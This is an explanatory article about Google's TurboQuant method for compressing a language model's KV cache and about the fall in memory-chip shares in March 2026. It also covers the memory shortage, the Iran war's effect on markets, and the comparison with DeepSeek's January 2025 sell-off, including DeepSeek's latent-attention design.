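# Google's TurboQuant, the DeepSeek comparison and the debate over AI memory demand

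## AI memory and the chip shortage before TurboQuant

On 24 March 2026 Google Research publicised TurboQuant, an algorithm that shrinks the working memory a language model uses while it answers. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) reported in the company's blog post, *TurboQuant*, that it cuts this memory by a factor of at least six. Shares in memory-chip makers fell within days, and the American companies lost almost $100 billion of market value that week, Bradshaw and Steer reported in the Financial Times. Investors who sold feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Many analysts replied that cheaper AI attracts more use, so efficiency could raise the demand for memory.

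### What a language model keeps in memory

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a text to work out what comes next. During training, a developer sets the weights by running enormous quantities of text through the model and correcting it over several weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed during inference, but the machine needs quick access to all of them. Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB in total. It therefore does not fit on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI processor with 80 GB of memory (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*).

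The text a model is processing also takes up memory. The model writes one token (a word piece) at a time, choosing each one based on all the earlier tokens. Each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the others, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. These lists do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache, which Zandieh and Mirrokni call a "digital cheat sheet".

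The model's design determines how much memory the cache needs per token. Singh calculates the bytes per token as 2 (one key and one value) × the number of layers × the number of key-value sets in each layer × the length of each list × the bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte for a few letters of text. A text of 128,000 tokens, roughly a long novel, needs 42 GB, and one of a million tokens needs 328 GB, more than four H100s can hold. Newer designs use fewer bytes per token, some of them far fewer, but the cache still grows in proportion to the context length, the amount of text the model handles at once.

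The cache also grows with the number of users, because each conversation normally needs its own, whereas a server can use one copy of the weights for everybody. *VeriCache* (2026) gives the example of a model with 64 GB of weights running on a single 80 GB processor. The remaining space holds the caches of about 50 requests at a time if each involves 2,000 tokens, but only one at 100,000 tokens. The hardware costs the same in both cases, so long texts are expensive to serve.

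The KV cache has only fairly recently come to need so much memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13-billion-weight model on a 40 GB processor, where the weights filled about 65% of the memory and the cache close to 30%. That model could handle 2,048 tokens. By 2026 the leading models accepted a million. *MosaicKV* (2026) gives the example of a small model with 8 billion weights that serves eight requests of 128,000 tokens each and needs 128 GB of cache, eight times the size of its weights. For short requests, the weights still take up more memory than the cache. But *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists several developments that enlarge the cache, including "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate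 thoughts before they answer, and services that add retrieved documents to a user's question.

Memory has to be fast as well as large. During inference, the processor can handle all the prompt's tokens together, much as it does in training. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the weights and read through the cache. By Singh's figures, an H100 can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but writing an answer for a single user requires only about one operation per byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity lies idle. Operators solve part of this problem by serving many users together, since one reading of the weights then serves all of them, but the processor must still read each user's cache separately. Hardware development has not helped much. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, note that the arithmetic speed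 of Nvidia's processors (on one standard measure) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose only 17-fold.

One remedy is quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. If the numbers in the cache lie between −1 and 1, sixteen bits can record a value such as 0.68 almost exactly. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, about 0.13 apart if evenly spaced, and the nearest to 0.68 is 0.73. Two bits leave four values (−1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1), so 0.68 becomes 1. Using four bits per number shrinks the 42 GB cache to 10.5 GB but introduces many small errors. Engineers were quantizing caches well before TurboQuant. In the work Singh surveys, the damage to a model's answers grows faster below four bits with simple methods, while more careful methods go down to three or two bits.

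### HBM, DRAM and NAND flash

An AI server contains three main kinds of memory chip. DRAM is the fast memory that any computer uses while it is working, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM stacked in up to 16 layers and mounted right beside the AI processor, with a very wide connection between the two. NAND flash, used in solid-state drives, is slower and cheaper and keeps its data without power. Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for a single unit of each. The last column below divides the 42 GB cache from Singh's example by the reading speed.

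| One unit | Capacity | Reading speed | Delay before data arrive | Time to read a 42 GB cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB per second | 10–100 nanoseconds | 0.03 seconds |
| DDR5 module (ordinary DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB per second | 10–100 nanoseconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB per second | tens of thousands of nanoseconds | 10.5 seconds |

A model reads its cache once for every token it writes. If the cache were on a single flash card, a sentence of twenty tokens would take three and a half minutes. The weights and the caches in active use therefore belong in HBM, which is also the expensive kind of memory. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary DRAM serves the server's main processor and can hold caches that do not fit in HBM. Flash holds the data that a model searches and, increasingly,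 caches that a user may need again later. In its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), the American chip maker Micron named moving caches onto drives, or "KV cache offload", as one reason for the growing demand for flash in data centres. A smaller cache could therefore affect sales of all three kinds of memory, though each also holds other data.

Few companies make these chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, took 36% and 32.1% of the world's DRAM revenue, and Micron took 22.4%, according to *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), a release from TrendForce, which tracks the memory market. The same three companies supply the HBM. Flash has slightly more suppliers. Samsung led with 28% of flash revenue in that quarter and the SK group had 22.1%, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026). Kioxia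 of Japan came third, followed by Micron and the American company Sandisk, which were almost level. Kioxia and Sandisk sell no DRAM, so their business depends on flash.

### The shortage of early 2026

Large buyers of memory, such as cloud companies and computer makers, mostly pay a contract price, which they negotiate with chip makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery. According to TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026), the steepest quarterly rises in DRAM prices until late 2025 had been around 35%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, contract prices for conventional DRAM (DRAM other than HBM) rose by 45–50%.

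On 2 February 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* raised the firm's forecast for first-quarter price increases from 55–60% to 90–95% for conventional DRAM, and from 33–38% to 55–60% for NAND flash. A month later, TrendForce raised the NAND flash forecast again, to 85–90%. If the DRAM forecast held, buyers would pay nearly three times as much for conventional DRAM at the end of March as they had six months earlier.

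Much of the demand came from a handful of companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $650 billion for 2026, mainly on data centres and their equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). They had spent $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Memory is only one part of those budgets, which also cover buildings, power supply and processors. TrendForce observed that as AI work spread from training to inference, cloud companies were adding general-purpose servers to their AI servers and ordering large amounts of ordinary DRAM as a result.

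Supply could not keep up, partly because of HBM. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, as a gigabyte of DDR5. Each wafer switched to HBM therefore removes more memory from the general market than it adds to the AI market. Flash makers were also switching some production lines to DRAM, where they expected better profits, which spread the shortage to flash. TrendForce expected the contract price of DRAM for personal computers to at least double in the quarter, and Micron warned that sales of PCs and smartphones could fall by more than a tenth in 2026, partly because of the memory shortage.

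Micron gave that warning on 18 March, six days before Google's post. It expected data centres to account for more than half of all memory demand, measured in bits, for the first time in 2026. It expected the industry's shipments, also measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% for DRAM and about 20% for flash, and said a lack of factory space was limiting growth. Micron did not expect the first wafers from its new plant in Idaho until mid-2027, or from a new flash plant in Singapore until the second half of 2028. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told CNBC that Micron could meet only "about 50% to two-thirds" of its key customers' requirements in the medium term, TechRadar reported.

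That last figure probably overstates the gap, because customers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. TrendForce noted that buyers were stockpiling and that suppliers had to judge their customers' "actual demand". Even with a generous allowance for this, chip makers had a long queue of unfilled orders. A moderate fall in the memory needed per request would have shortened that queue before it left any factory idle.

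### Booms, gluts and the share rally

Investors still had reason to be nervous, because memory shortages tend to end in gluts. One maker's DRAM is much like another's, and large customers buy whichever is cheaper. The Asia Business Daily's *Why Does the 'Bandochae Boritgogae' Occur?*, an article from the 2023 slump whose title refers to a lean season for semiconductors, explains why makers keep producing even as prices fall. Running factories as full as possible keeps the cost per chip down, and a maker that cuts output risks losing customers to its rivals. So they all continue producing, sometimes at a loss, and the glut deepens. New factories can add to it because they take years to build, and one begun at the height of a shortage may open after the shortage has ended.

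In 2022, memory companies promised steadier earnings, citing more disciplined management and new markets such as cloud services. Less than a year later, Fortune (2023) described warehouses full of unsold chips, cancelled orders and one of the worst routs in the sector's history. "This downturn has proved everybody was wrong," said Avril Wu of TrendForce. Three years later, the case for a lasting boom again rested on new demand, this time from AI. Micron also had firmer evidence in its first five-year supply agreement with specific commitments from the customer, though one such contract does little to protect a whole industry.

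Memory makers' share prices had risen with the shortage. Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*, citing CNBC, reports that Samsung's shares gained almost 200% in the year before Google's announcement, and those of Micron and SK Hynix more than 300%. Sherwood News' *Inside Sandisk’s transformation from thumb drive dinosaur to the hottest trade* put Sandisk's rise at nearly 1,000% in the five months after August 2025, which surprised even the company. Bradshaw and Steer describe memory and storage companies as Wall Street's biggest winners from AI in early 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet were losing ground because investors worried about the scale of AI spending.

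Scarcity accounted for most of the profits behind these gains. Micron's DRAM revenue grew by 74% in the quarter it reported on 18 March, but the quantity it shipped rose by only a mid-single-digit percentage, and higher prices accounted for nearly all the rest. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 57% to 75% in three months. Such profits can shrink quickly when a shortage eases, even if customers keep buying as many chips. Investors had been betting that the shortage would last well into 2027, but some were evidently looking for a reason to sell even before the news about TurboQuant. Micron's results beat every forecast by a wide margin, yet SiliconANGLE's *Micron’s earnings crush forecasts on memory chip demand* (2026) reported that Micron's shares fell by more than 4% the same evening.

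## How memory stocks fell after Google's announcement

Micron's shares kept falling after that evening. They closed at about $462 on 18 March, shortly before the results came out, and at $444.27 the next day, down 3.78%, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, March 19*. By the close on 24 March, the day of Google's blog post, they were at about $395.50. Micron had lost 14% of its value in four trading days, and TurboQuant could have affected only the last of them, when the shares fell 2.18%.

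### From 24 March to 1 April

Press reports of the episode mix closing prices, the day's lowest prices and prices at the time of filing. The table gives closing prices, with the change from the previous day in brackets. Some are calculated from the percentage change and the close on the day before or after. Micron's prices from 30 March onwards come from Options Analysis Suite's *MU Options History* (2026) and were recorded near the end of trading. The KOSPI is South Korea's main share index.

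| Date | Micron (dollars) | Samsung (won) | SK Hynix (won) | KOSPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 395.50 (−2.2%) | 189,700 (+1.8%) | 986,000 (+5.7%) | +2.7% |
| 25 March | 382 (−3.4%) | 189,000 (−0.4%) | 995,000 (+0.9%) | +1.6% |
| 26 March | 355 (−7.0%) | 180,100 (−4.7%) | 933,000 (−6.2%) | −3.2% |
| 27 March | about 357 (+0.5%) | 179,700 (−0.2%) | 922,000 (−1.2%) | −0.4% |
| 30 March | 322 (almost −10%) | 176,300 (−1.9%) | 873,000 (−5.3%) | −3.0% |
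| 31 March | 335 (+4%) | 167,200 (−5.2%) | 807,000 (−7.6%) | −4.3% |
| 1 April | 369 (+10%) | 188,100 (+12.5%) | 891,000 (+10.4%) | +8.4% |

The Korean exchange opens at 8 p.m. New York time, so if Google published its post during the American working day, investors in Seoul could have read it before trading began on 25 March. They showed no alarm that day, as SK Hynix rose slightly and Samsung fell by 0.37%. However, DigitalToday reported that hopes for an end to the war between the United States and Iran had lifted the whole market.

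The first losses came in New York later on the 25th, when Micron fell 3.40% and Sandisk also fell. Asian stocks followed on the 26th. SK Hynix fell "as much as 6.4%" during the day, according to Schussler in *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt*. It closed down 6.23% and Samsung closed down 4.71%, according to Kim (2026) in *Foreign investors dump about 3 trillion won; KOSPI tumbles 3%*. Trading Economics' *South Korean Stocks Slip on Diplomatic Uncertainty* (2026) reported losses of only 3.82% for SK Hynix and 2.83% for Samsung at another point in the session. Kioxia fell 6.4% according to Schussler and almost 6% according to Quartz.

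That evening in New York, Micron had its worst day so far. Weiss Ratings' *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU) Down 5.5%* reported the shares at $363.59 while they were still falling. They closed at $355.46, down 6.97%, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, March 26*. Western Digital and Seagate, which make hard disks, fell 7.70% and 8.33%.

The market steadied by the close on Friday 27 March. The KOSPI fell more than 4% during the day but ended only 0.40% lower, and Samsung finished at 179,700 won, 400 won below Thursday's close.

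On Monday 30 March, Micron fell by nearly 10%, Western Digital by 9%, Sandisk by 7% and Seagate by 4.6%, according to Malik's *MU, SNDK, WDC, STX* (2026). Micron ended the day near $322, about 30% below its price before the results. In Seoul, SK Hynix closed down 5.31% and Samsung 1.89%, Oh reported. Both had fallen further during the day. Financial News' *KOSPI rebounds to the 5,270 level on institutional buying; KOSDAQ at 1,110* (2026) lists lows of 862,000 won for SK Hynix and 170,600 won for Samsung, alongside falls of 4.86% and 3.51%, but measured from Friday's closes, those lows are falls of 6.5% and 5.1%.

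Samsung and SK Hynix reached their lowest closes on 31 March, when Micron was already recovering. Between 24 March and their lows, Micron and SK Hynix each lost a little over 18%, and Samsung lost 12%.

### What the $100 billion covers

The best-known figure for that week's losses is Bradshaw and Steer's "almost $100bn". It covers only American companies. The period runs from the close on Friday 20 March, two trading days before the first session after Google's post, to the following Friday, so it excludes Micron's large fall on the 30th. Micron accounts for more than $70 billion of the total and Sandisk for about $15 billion. Most of the rest seems to come from Western Digital and Seagate, which Bradshaw and Steer say lost "billions" each.

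Some of this loss came too early to be a reaction to Google's announcement. Micron's shares fell by about $67 between 20 March and the close on 26 March, and $27 of that fall came by the close on the 24th. On that basis, about 40% of Micron's part of the total, or nearly $30 billion, was lost before investors had a full trading session to react to the news. The $100 billion figure fairly measures what shareholders lost that week but overstates what they lost after the announcement.

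Other reports overstated the link further. Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026) called TurboQuant the "proximate trigger" of six straight daily falls, from 19 to 26 March, that together exceeded 20%. More than half of that loss came in the first three days, before Google had published anything.

### Eleven months between the paper and the sell-off

Zandieh, Mirrokni and their co-authors had put the TurboQuant paper online in April 2025, eleven months before the blog post. But Bradshaw and Steer wrote of a Google paper "published this week", and investors reacted as though the method were new.

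The timing of the fall is hard to reconcile with the textbook view that share prices quickly reflect public information. Anyone could have downloaded the paper in 2025. If it was bad news for memory makers, their shares should have fallen then, and a blog post describing the same method should have had little effect.

Part of the answer may be that the paper mattered less in 2025. Micron's shares traded as low as $65 that spring, according to Macrotrends' *Micron Technology* (2026), and the price did not yet depend on an extreme shortage. By March 2026 the price was about six times as high, supported by profits that came largely from scarcity. A method that saves memory threatens such profits far more than ordinary ones, so an investor could reasonably have ignored TurboQuant in 2025 and worried about it a year later. But memory had already been scarce for months by then, so this does not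 explain why investors became worried on 25 March in particular.

Publicity explains the date better. A fund manager who came across the paper would have had to work out what a KV cache is, how much of a server's memory it fills and how that affects orders for chips. The blog post gave a single number, a sixfold saving in memory, which anyone could see might ease a shortage. Many readers then saw inaccurate accounts of that saving. Bradshaw and Steer wrote that TurboQuant would "radically compress AI models", although it compresses the cache, not the model's weights. Schussler wrote that it would reduce the cost of training, which it does not affect. Investors who relied on such summaries would have expected much larger savings than the paper supports.

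The post might also have contained news, because a company that promotes a method may be planning to use it. An announcement that TurboQuant was running across Google's data centres would have been a good reason to revise forecasts of memory demand, but Google made none. Quartz described the method as a laboratory development that had not been widely deployed. Google's researchers were to present it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April.

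Some sellers were probably reacting to each other. Investors in Seoul could have sold in response to the post itself on the 25th but didn't, then sold heavily the next morning after Micron and Sandisk had fallen in New York. Kang Jin-hyuk of Shinhan Securities described the same sequence in Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Drops Below 5,500 During Session... KOSDAQ Also Turns Lower*, saying that the American shares weakened after the announcement and that this led Korean chip shares to do worse than the market. In these circumstances, investors with no opinion about cache compression could sell simply because they expected others to.

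This suggests that investors respond to technical research when someone presents it in a form they can trade on, which may be long after publication. The delay doesn't show whether they judged the research well or badly, and we can infer little about the method's importance from the timing of the fall.

### The war with Iran

Investors were also worried about the war with Iran, which had begun on 28 February and pushed up oil prices, the dollar and interest rates. A source in the Korean investment industry told Financial News that chip shares suffered more than most because they depend heavily on foreign buyers (*KOSPI Quickly Recovers 5,800*, 2026). Foreigners sold more Korean shares than they bought on every trading day from 19 to 31 March, a run that began three sessions before Google's post.

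The worst day in Seoul during this period was Monday 23 March, before TurboQuant drew attention. The KOSPI fell by 6.49% (Financial News' *KOSPI Falls Below 5,500 on Heavy Foreign and Institutional Selling*, 2026), and Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 6%. SK Hynix regained 5.68% the next day, after President Trump announced a five-day halt to attacks on Iran. Financial News' *KOSPI Partially Recovers from Previous Day’s Plunge, but Volatility Persists* (2026) also mentions cheaper oil and lower bond yields. The fall on the 26th, which newspapers around the world attributed to TurboQuant, took SK Hynix back to 933,000 won, its closing price on the 23rd. It erased two days of gains that had come mostly from hopes of peace.

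The size of that fall was not unusual for SK Hynix either. In percentage terms, the stock lost 1.9 times as much as the KOSPI on 26 March. It had risen 2.1 times as much as the index on 24 March, and it fell 1.8 times as much on 30 and 31 March. Judging by those other days, a loss of about 6% is roughly what one would expect on a bad day for the whole market, even without any news about memory.

This comparison understates TurboQuant's effect, because Samsung and SK Hynix are the largest companies in the KOSPI and investors who sold them over TurboQuant also pulled down the index. But those sales can't explain all of the index's fall, since insurance shares lost 4.68% on the 26th, almost as much as electronics shares. Kang attributed that day's fall to both Iran's unclear position on peace talks and the bad news about memory, and the figures fit his account better than either cause alone.

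There is less evidence that TurboQuant caused the later falls in Seoul. Oh attributed the losses of 30 March to the war. On the 31st, according to Financial News' *Foreign Investors Sell for 9 Straight Days Amid Middle East Tensions* (2026), investors feared that a long war would disrupt supplies of the raw materials that chip factories need. Kang cited TurboQuant again that day, as one of two reasons for Micron's overnight fall. The other was that forecasters had cut their estimates of laptop and smartphone sales. Because both products contain a great deal of memory, those cuts were arguably more direct evidence about demand than an algorithm that few companies were using.

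### Micron's results and profit-taking

TurboQuant cannot account for Micron's decline after its results. The shares had risen by 25% in the eight sessions before the results, so Stocktwits' *Micron Pulls An Nvidia* concluded that the share price already reflected most of the good news. The results also included a plan to spend more than $25 billion on factories and equipment in Micron's 2026 financial year, which shareholders had reason to read as a warning, given the industry's history of gluts.

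Micron's shares lost about $140 between the close on 18 March and the low on 30 March. 47% of that loss came by the close on 24 March. Another 29% came on 25 and 26 March, the two days on which the press most often blamed TurboQuant, and the remaining 24% came on 30 March, after a slight rise on the 27th. Even if TurboQuant had caused all of the loss after 24 March, it would account for only a little over half of the total.

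TurboQuant was certainly not the only cause of Micron's fall. The Nasdaq, an index of mainly technology shares, fell 2.38% on 26 March, and Yahoo Finance listed analysts' downgrades and doubts about the quality of Micron's earnings alongside the worry about compression. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Micron's on the 26th and adding all of Micron's fall on the 25th gives about eight percentage points. That is a generous estimate of TurboQuant's effect over the two days, because a share as volatile as Micron's usually falls more than the index when the market is weak. Micron fell less on the 25th, the first full session after the post, than in three of the four sessions before it.

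The fall in hard-disk makers' shares is another reason for caution. Western Digital and Seagate fell further than Micron on the 26th, although hard disks are much too slow to hold a cache that a model is using. Some investors may have treated all storage companies alike, and others may have been selling whatever had risen most.

Several professionals thought profit-taking best explained the fall. Quartz reported that Ben Barringer of the investment manager Quilter Cheviot thought shareholders were cashing out after a long rise in a cyclical industry. He said TurboQuant had "added to the pressure" but was "evolutionary, not revolutionary". Travis Prentice of Informed Momentum Company told Bradshaw and Steer that after such "tremendous runs" any marginal news could reasonably dent the shares, and that it made sense to take some profits in a troubled market. Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors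 made the same point about Kioxia, whose shares had gained 700% since the end of August. JPMorgan's trading desk also expected some profit-taking but saw no near-term threat to memory consumption.

Profit-taking helps to explain why a modest piece of news could have a visible effect. Many shareholders had large gains, and even excellent results had failed to push Micron higher. But profit-taking explains little about why people sold on one day and not another, since almost anyone who sells after a rise of several hundred per cent is taking a profit. Prentice and Barringer both treat TurboQuant as what prompted the selling and the earlier rally as the reason so many were ready to sell. The daily prices support this view. TurboQuant probably took several per cent off memory shares on 25 and 26 March, in a fall that had started without it and that the war and weaker forecasts for laptops and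 phones then prolonged.

### How soon the shares recovered

The rebound began in New York on 31 March and reached Seoul the next day, when the KOSPI rose 8.44%. Asia Business Daily's *Record-Breaking Sidecar Triggered as Both Markets Rebound Sharply* attributed the rise to expectations that the war would end. Samsung gained 12.5% in one session, bringing it to within 1% of its 24 March price. Business Recorder's *South Korean shares end 4.5% lower as Iran ceasefire hopes fade* (2026) reported that the KOSPI fell 4.47% on 2 April, after Trump vowed in a televised speech to continue hitting targets in Iran.

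Samsung first closed above its 24 March level on Monday 6 April, at 193,100 won, according to *KOSPI Closes Around 5,450 on Institutional Buying* (Kim, 2026). SK Hynix was still about 7% below its own 24 March level on 7 April, but passed it the next day, rising 12.77% to 1,033,000 won after the United States and Iran agreed a two-week truce. Samsung had also just reported record profits, which helped both companies, but the truce lifted the whole market by nearly 7% that day.

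Micron was slower to recover. Options Analysis Suite recorded its price at $365.46 on 2 April, still 8% below its level on 24 March. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *Micron Worries Pile Up Ahead of Rival’s $10 Billion US Listing* (2026) reported that concerns about memory and the war were still hurting Micron, and that it faced new competition for investors from SK Hynix, which planned to list its shares in the United States. Micron regained its 24 March level during the following week. On 14 April, three weeks after Google's post, it closed at a record $465.66, slightly above its price on the day of its March results.

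## Why TurboQuant was compared to DeepSeek

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, called TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek" in a post on X. According to Quartz, he added that the industry could still do far more to improve the "speed, memory usage, power consumption, and multi-tenant utilization" of inference. Multi-tenant utilization is how well one machine serves many customers at once. Traders Union's *Matthew Prince notes untapped optimization opportunities in Google’s DeepSeek AI* reports that several Cloudflare teams were working on the same problems. Cloudflare runs AI models for its customers, so it benefits from cheaper inference. Prince was writing about engineering, and neither outlet quotes him on the demand for chips.

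The phrase soon took on another meaning. Investors knew DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, mainly for the day in January 2025 when its cheap models set off the largest one-day loss of market value in American history. Quartz quoted Prince in an article about falling memory shares. His remark appeared between the losses and analysts' views on chip demand, so it looked like an explanation of the sell-off. By late April, DeepInfra's *What Is Google TurboQuant* (2026) described him as calling TurboQuant Google's "DeepSeek moment". Traders Union mistook DeepSeek for a Google product.

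Investors could use the DeepSeek comparison to argue for selling memory shares, because Nvidia's stock had crashed in a day, or for buying them, because Nvidia had recovered over the following year and AI companies had gone on to spend more than ever.

### The sell-off of January 2025

DeepSeek began as part of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading, and became a separate company in May 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a model with 671 billion weights that, by DeepSeek's own tests, performed about as well as the leading American models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, assuming that each processor rented for $2 an hour. The training took 2.788 million processor-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls.

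DeepSeek stated in the report that this sum left out its earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it for the whole cost of building the model, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* noted. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared this to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and would cost a further $944 million to run. Those figures don't measure the cost of V3 either, since DeepSeek shared its processors with the hedge fund and used them for several years' work.

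Investors took little notice until January, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek claimed that R1 was as effective as OpenAI's o1, and its app displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1, on top of the cost of V3, at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. DeepSeek also planned to charge other firms less than a tenth as much for access to V3 as Anthropic charged for Claude, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*.

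On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86%, wiping out $589 billion of its market value, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The Edge Singapore reported that the previous record loss, about $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's. California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* puts the January loss slightly higher, at $593.7 billion, and reports that the Nasdaq fell by more than 3%. Other chip makers' shares fell by double-digit percentages, according to Nusca (2025). Investors reasoned that if a small company could train a leading model so cheaply, American companies might have ordered far more processors than they needed.

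Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed the same day. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. The Jevons paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) called this a "happy spin", and Nadella had good reason to offer one. Microsoft was due to report its results two days later, and Fortune expected investors to ask what DeepSeek's success meant for the company's AI spending. Nadella thought the affair was "all good news", according to Dyos (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’*. It may well have been for Microsoft, which buys chips and sells AI services and so could gain from cheaper AI whether or not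 the demand for chips grew.

Some early evidence supported him. On 31 January, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models had already created enough new demand to affect the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors. They thought the Jevons paradox was overstated but closer to the truth than the prediction of a glut.

By the time Google publicised TurboQuant, the DeepSeek scare looked like a false alarm. Nvidia's shares did not regain their earlier price until June 2025, partly because new American tariffs pulled the whole market down in April, but in October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. The large cloud companies also kept building. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion in 2026, about 80% more than in 2025.

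### How closely the two episodes match

| | DeepSeek, January 2025 | TurboQuant, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What became cheaper | Training a leading model, and using it | Storing the KV cache during inference |
| What people could use | Finished models and a popular app | A research algorithm, not widely deployed |
| Who developed it | A Chinese rival to American AI companies | Google, a large buyer of chips |
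| Time since the technical paper | One month (V3) | Eleven months |
| Companies at the centre of the fall | Nvidia | Makers of memory chips |
| Best-known loss | $589 billion in one day (Nvidia) | Almost $100 billion in one week (American memory and storage companies) |
| Fall in a leading share | 17% in one day (Nvidia) | 10% in two days (Micron, 25 and 26 March) |

The DeepSeek loss was about six times as large in dollars, mostly because Nvidia was worth so much more than any memory maker. The percentage falls were much closer. A 10% fall was a strong reaction given how little TurboQuant changed in practice, even though other bad news contributed to it.

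In January 2025, investors feared that chip makers might sell fewer processors and that American AI companies might lose customers to a cheap Chinese competitor. Fortune described the second worry as a fear that America's grip on AI development was slipping. TurboQuant raised only the worry about chip sales. Google had published the method for anyone to use, so it gave no company an obvious lead over its rivals.

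DeepSeek also released models that anyone could download and use at once. Companies that wanted to run them needed processors, which probably explains how DeepSeek could affect chip prices within days. TurboQuant gives users no new model to try. It could raise demand for chips only indirectly, if operators adopted it and then lowered their prices or offered longer texts, and if customers responded by using AI more, which could take months or years. But few operators have adopted it, so it can't yet have reduced anyone's orders for memory either.

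Nvidia's recovery is also a poor guide to memory makers' recovery, because they are in different businesses. Nvidia had few close competitors in AI processors, while memory makers' profits depended on the shortage.

The comparison works better as a description of how investors behave. In both cases, they reacted to research that had been public for some time, after DeepSeek's app and Google's blog post made it famous. People also repeated one figure from each without its limits. DeepSeek's $5.6 million excluded the cost of the research behind the model, and Google's sixfold memory saving applies only to the cache.

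### DeepSeek's own method of shrinking the cache

The DeepSeek models that alarmed investors in January 2025 already had an unusually small KV cache because they used a design called multi-head latent attention. A model compares tokens through many "attention heads", which run in parallel and capture different relationships in the text. In the original attention design, each head stores its own key and value for every token. In many later models, groups of heads share keys and values. Llama-3-70B, which uses this sharing, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer.

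With latent attention, the model condenses the information about each token into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the server stores that instead of the keys and values. The model can compute each head's keys and values by multiplying the latent vector by fixed matrices, or tables of numbers. DeepSeek trains these matrices with the rest of the model, so the latent vector tends to keep the information the heads need. The server also stores one short key that records the token's position.

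According to Singh, the latent vector in DeepSeek-V2 has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, for a total of 576 per layer across all heads. V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number its cache takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report the same figure in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* and compare it with 327,680 bytes for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

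The method requires more arithmetic when the model generates its answer, as Epoch AI points out. This drawback is often worth accepting, because the processor's arithmetic units would otherwise spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

The best-known figure for the saving, 93.3%, comes from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on V2, the model that introduced the method. DeepSeek was comparing V2 with its earlier model, DeepSeek 67B, and had also quantized V2's cache to about six bits per number, although Patel and colleagues describe the figure as the saving over standard attention. Figures in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) imply that DeepSeek 67B needed about 389,000 bytes of cache per token. Latent attention alone reduces this to 69,000, saving 82%, and storing six bits per number instead of sixteen reduces it further to 26,000, which gives the 93.3%.

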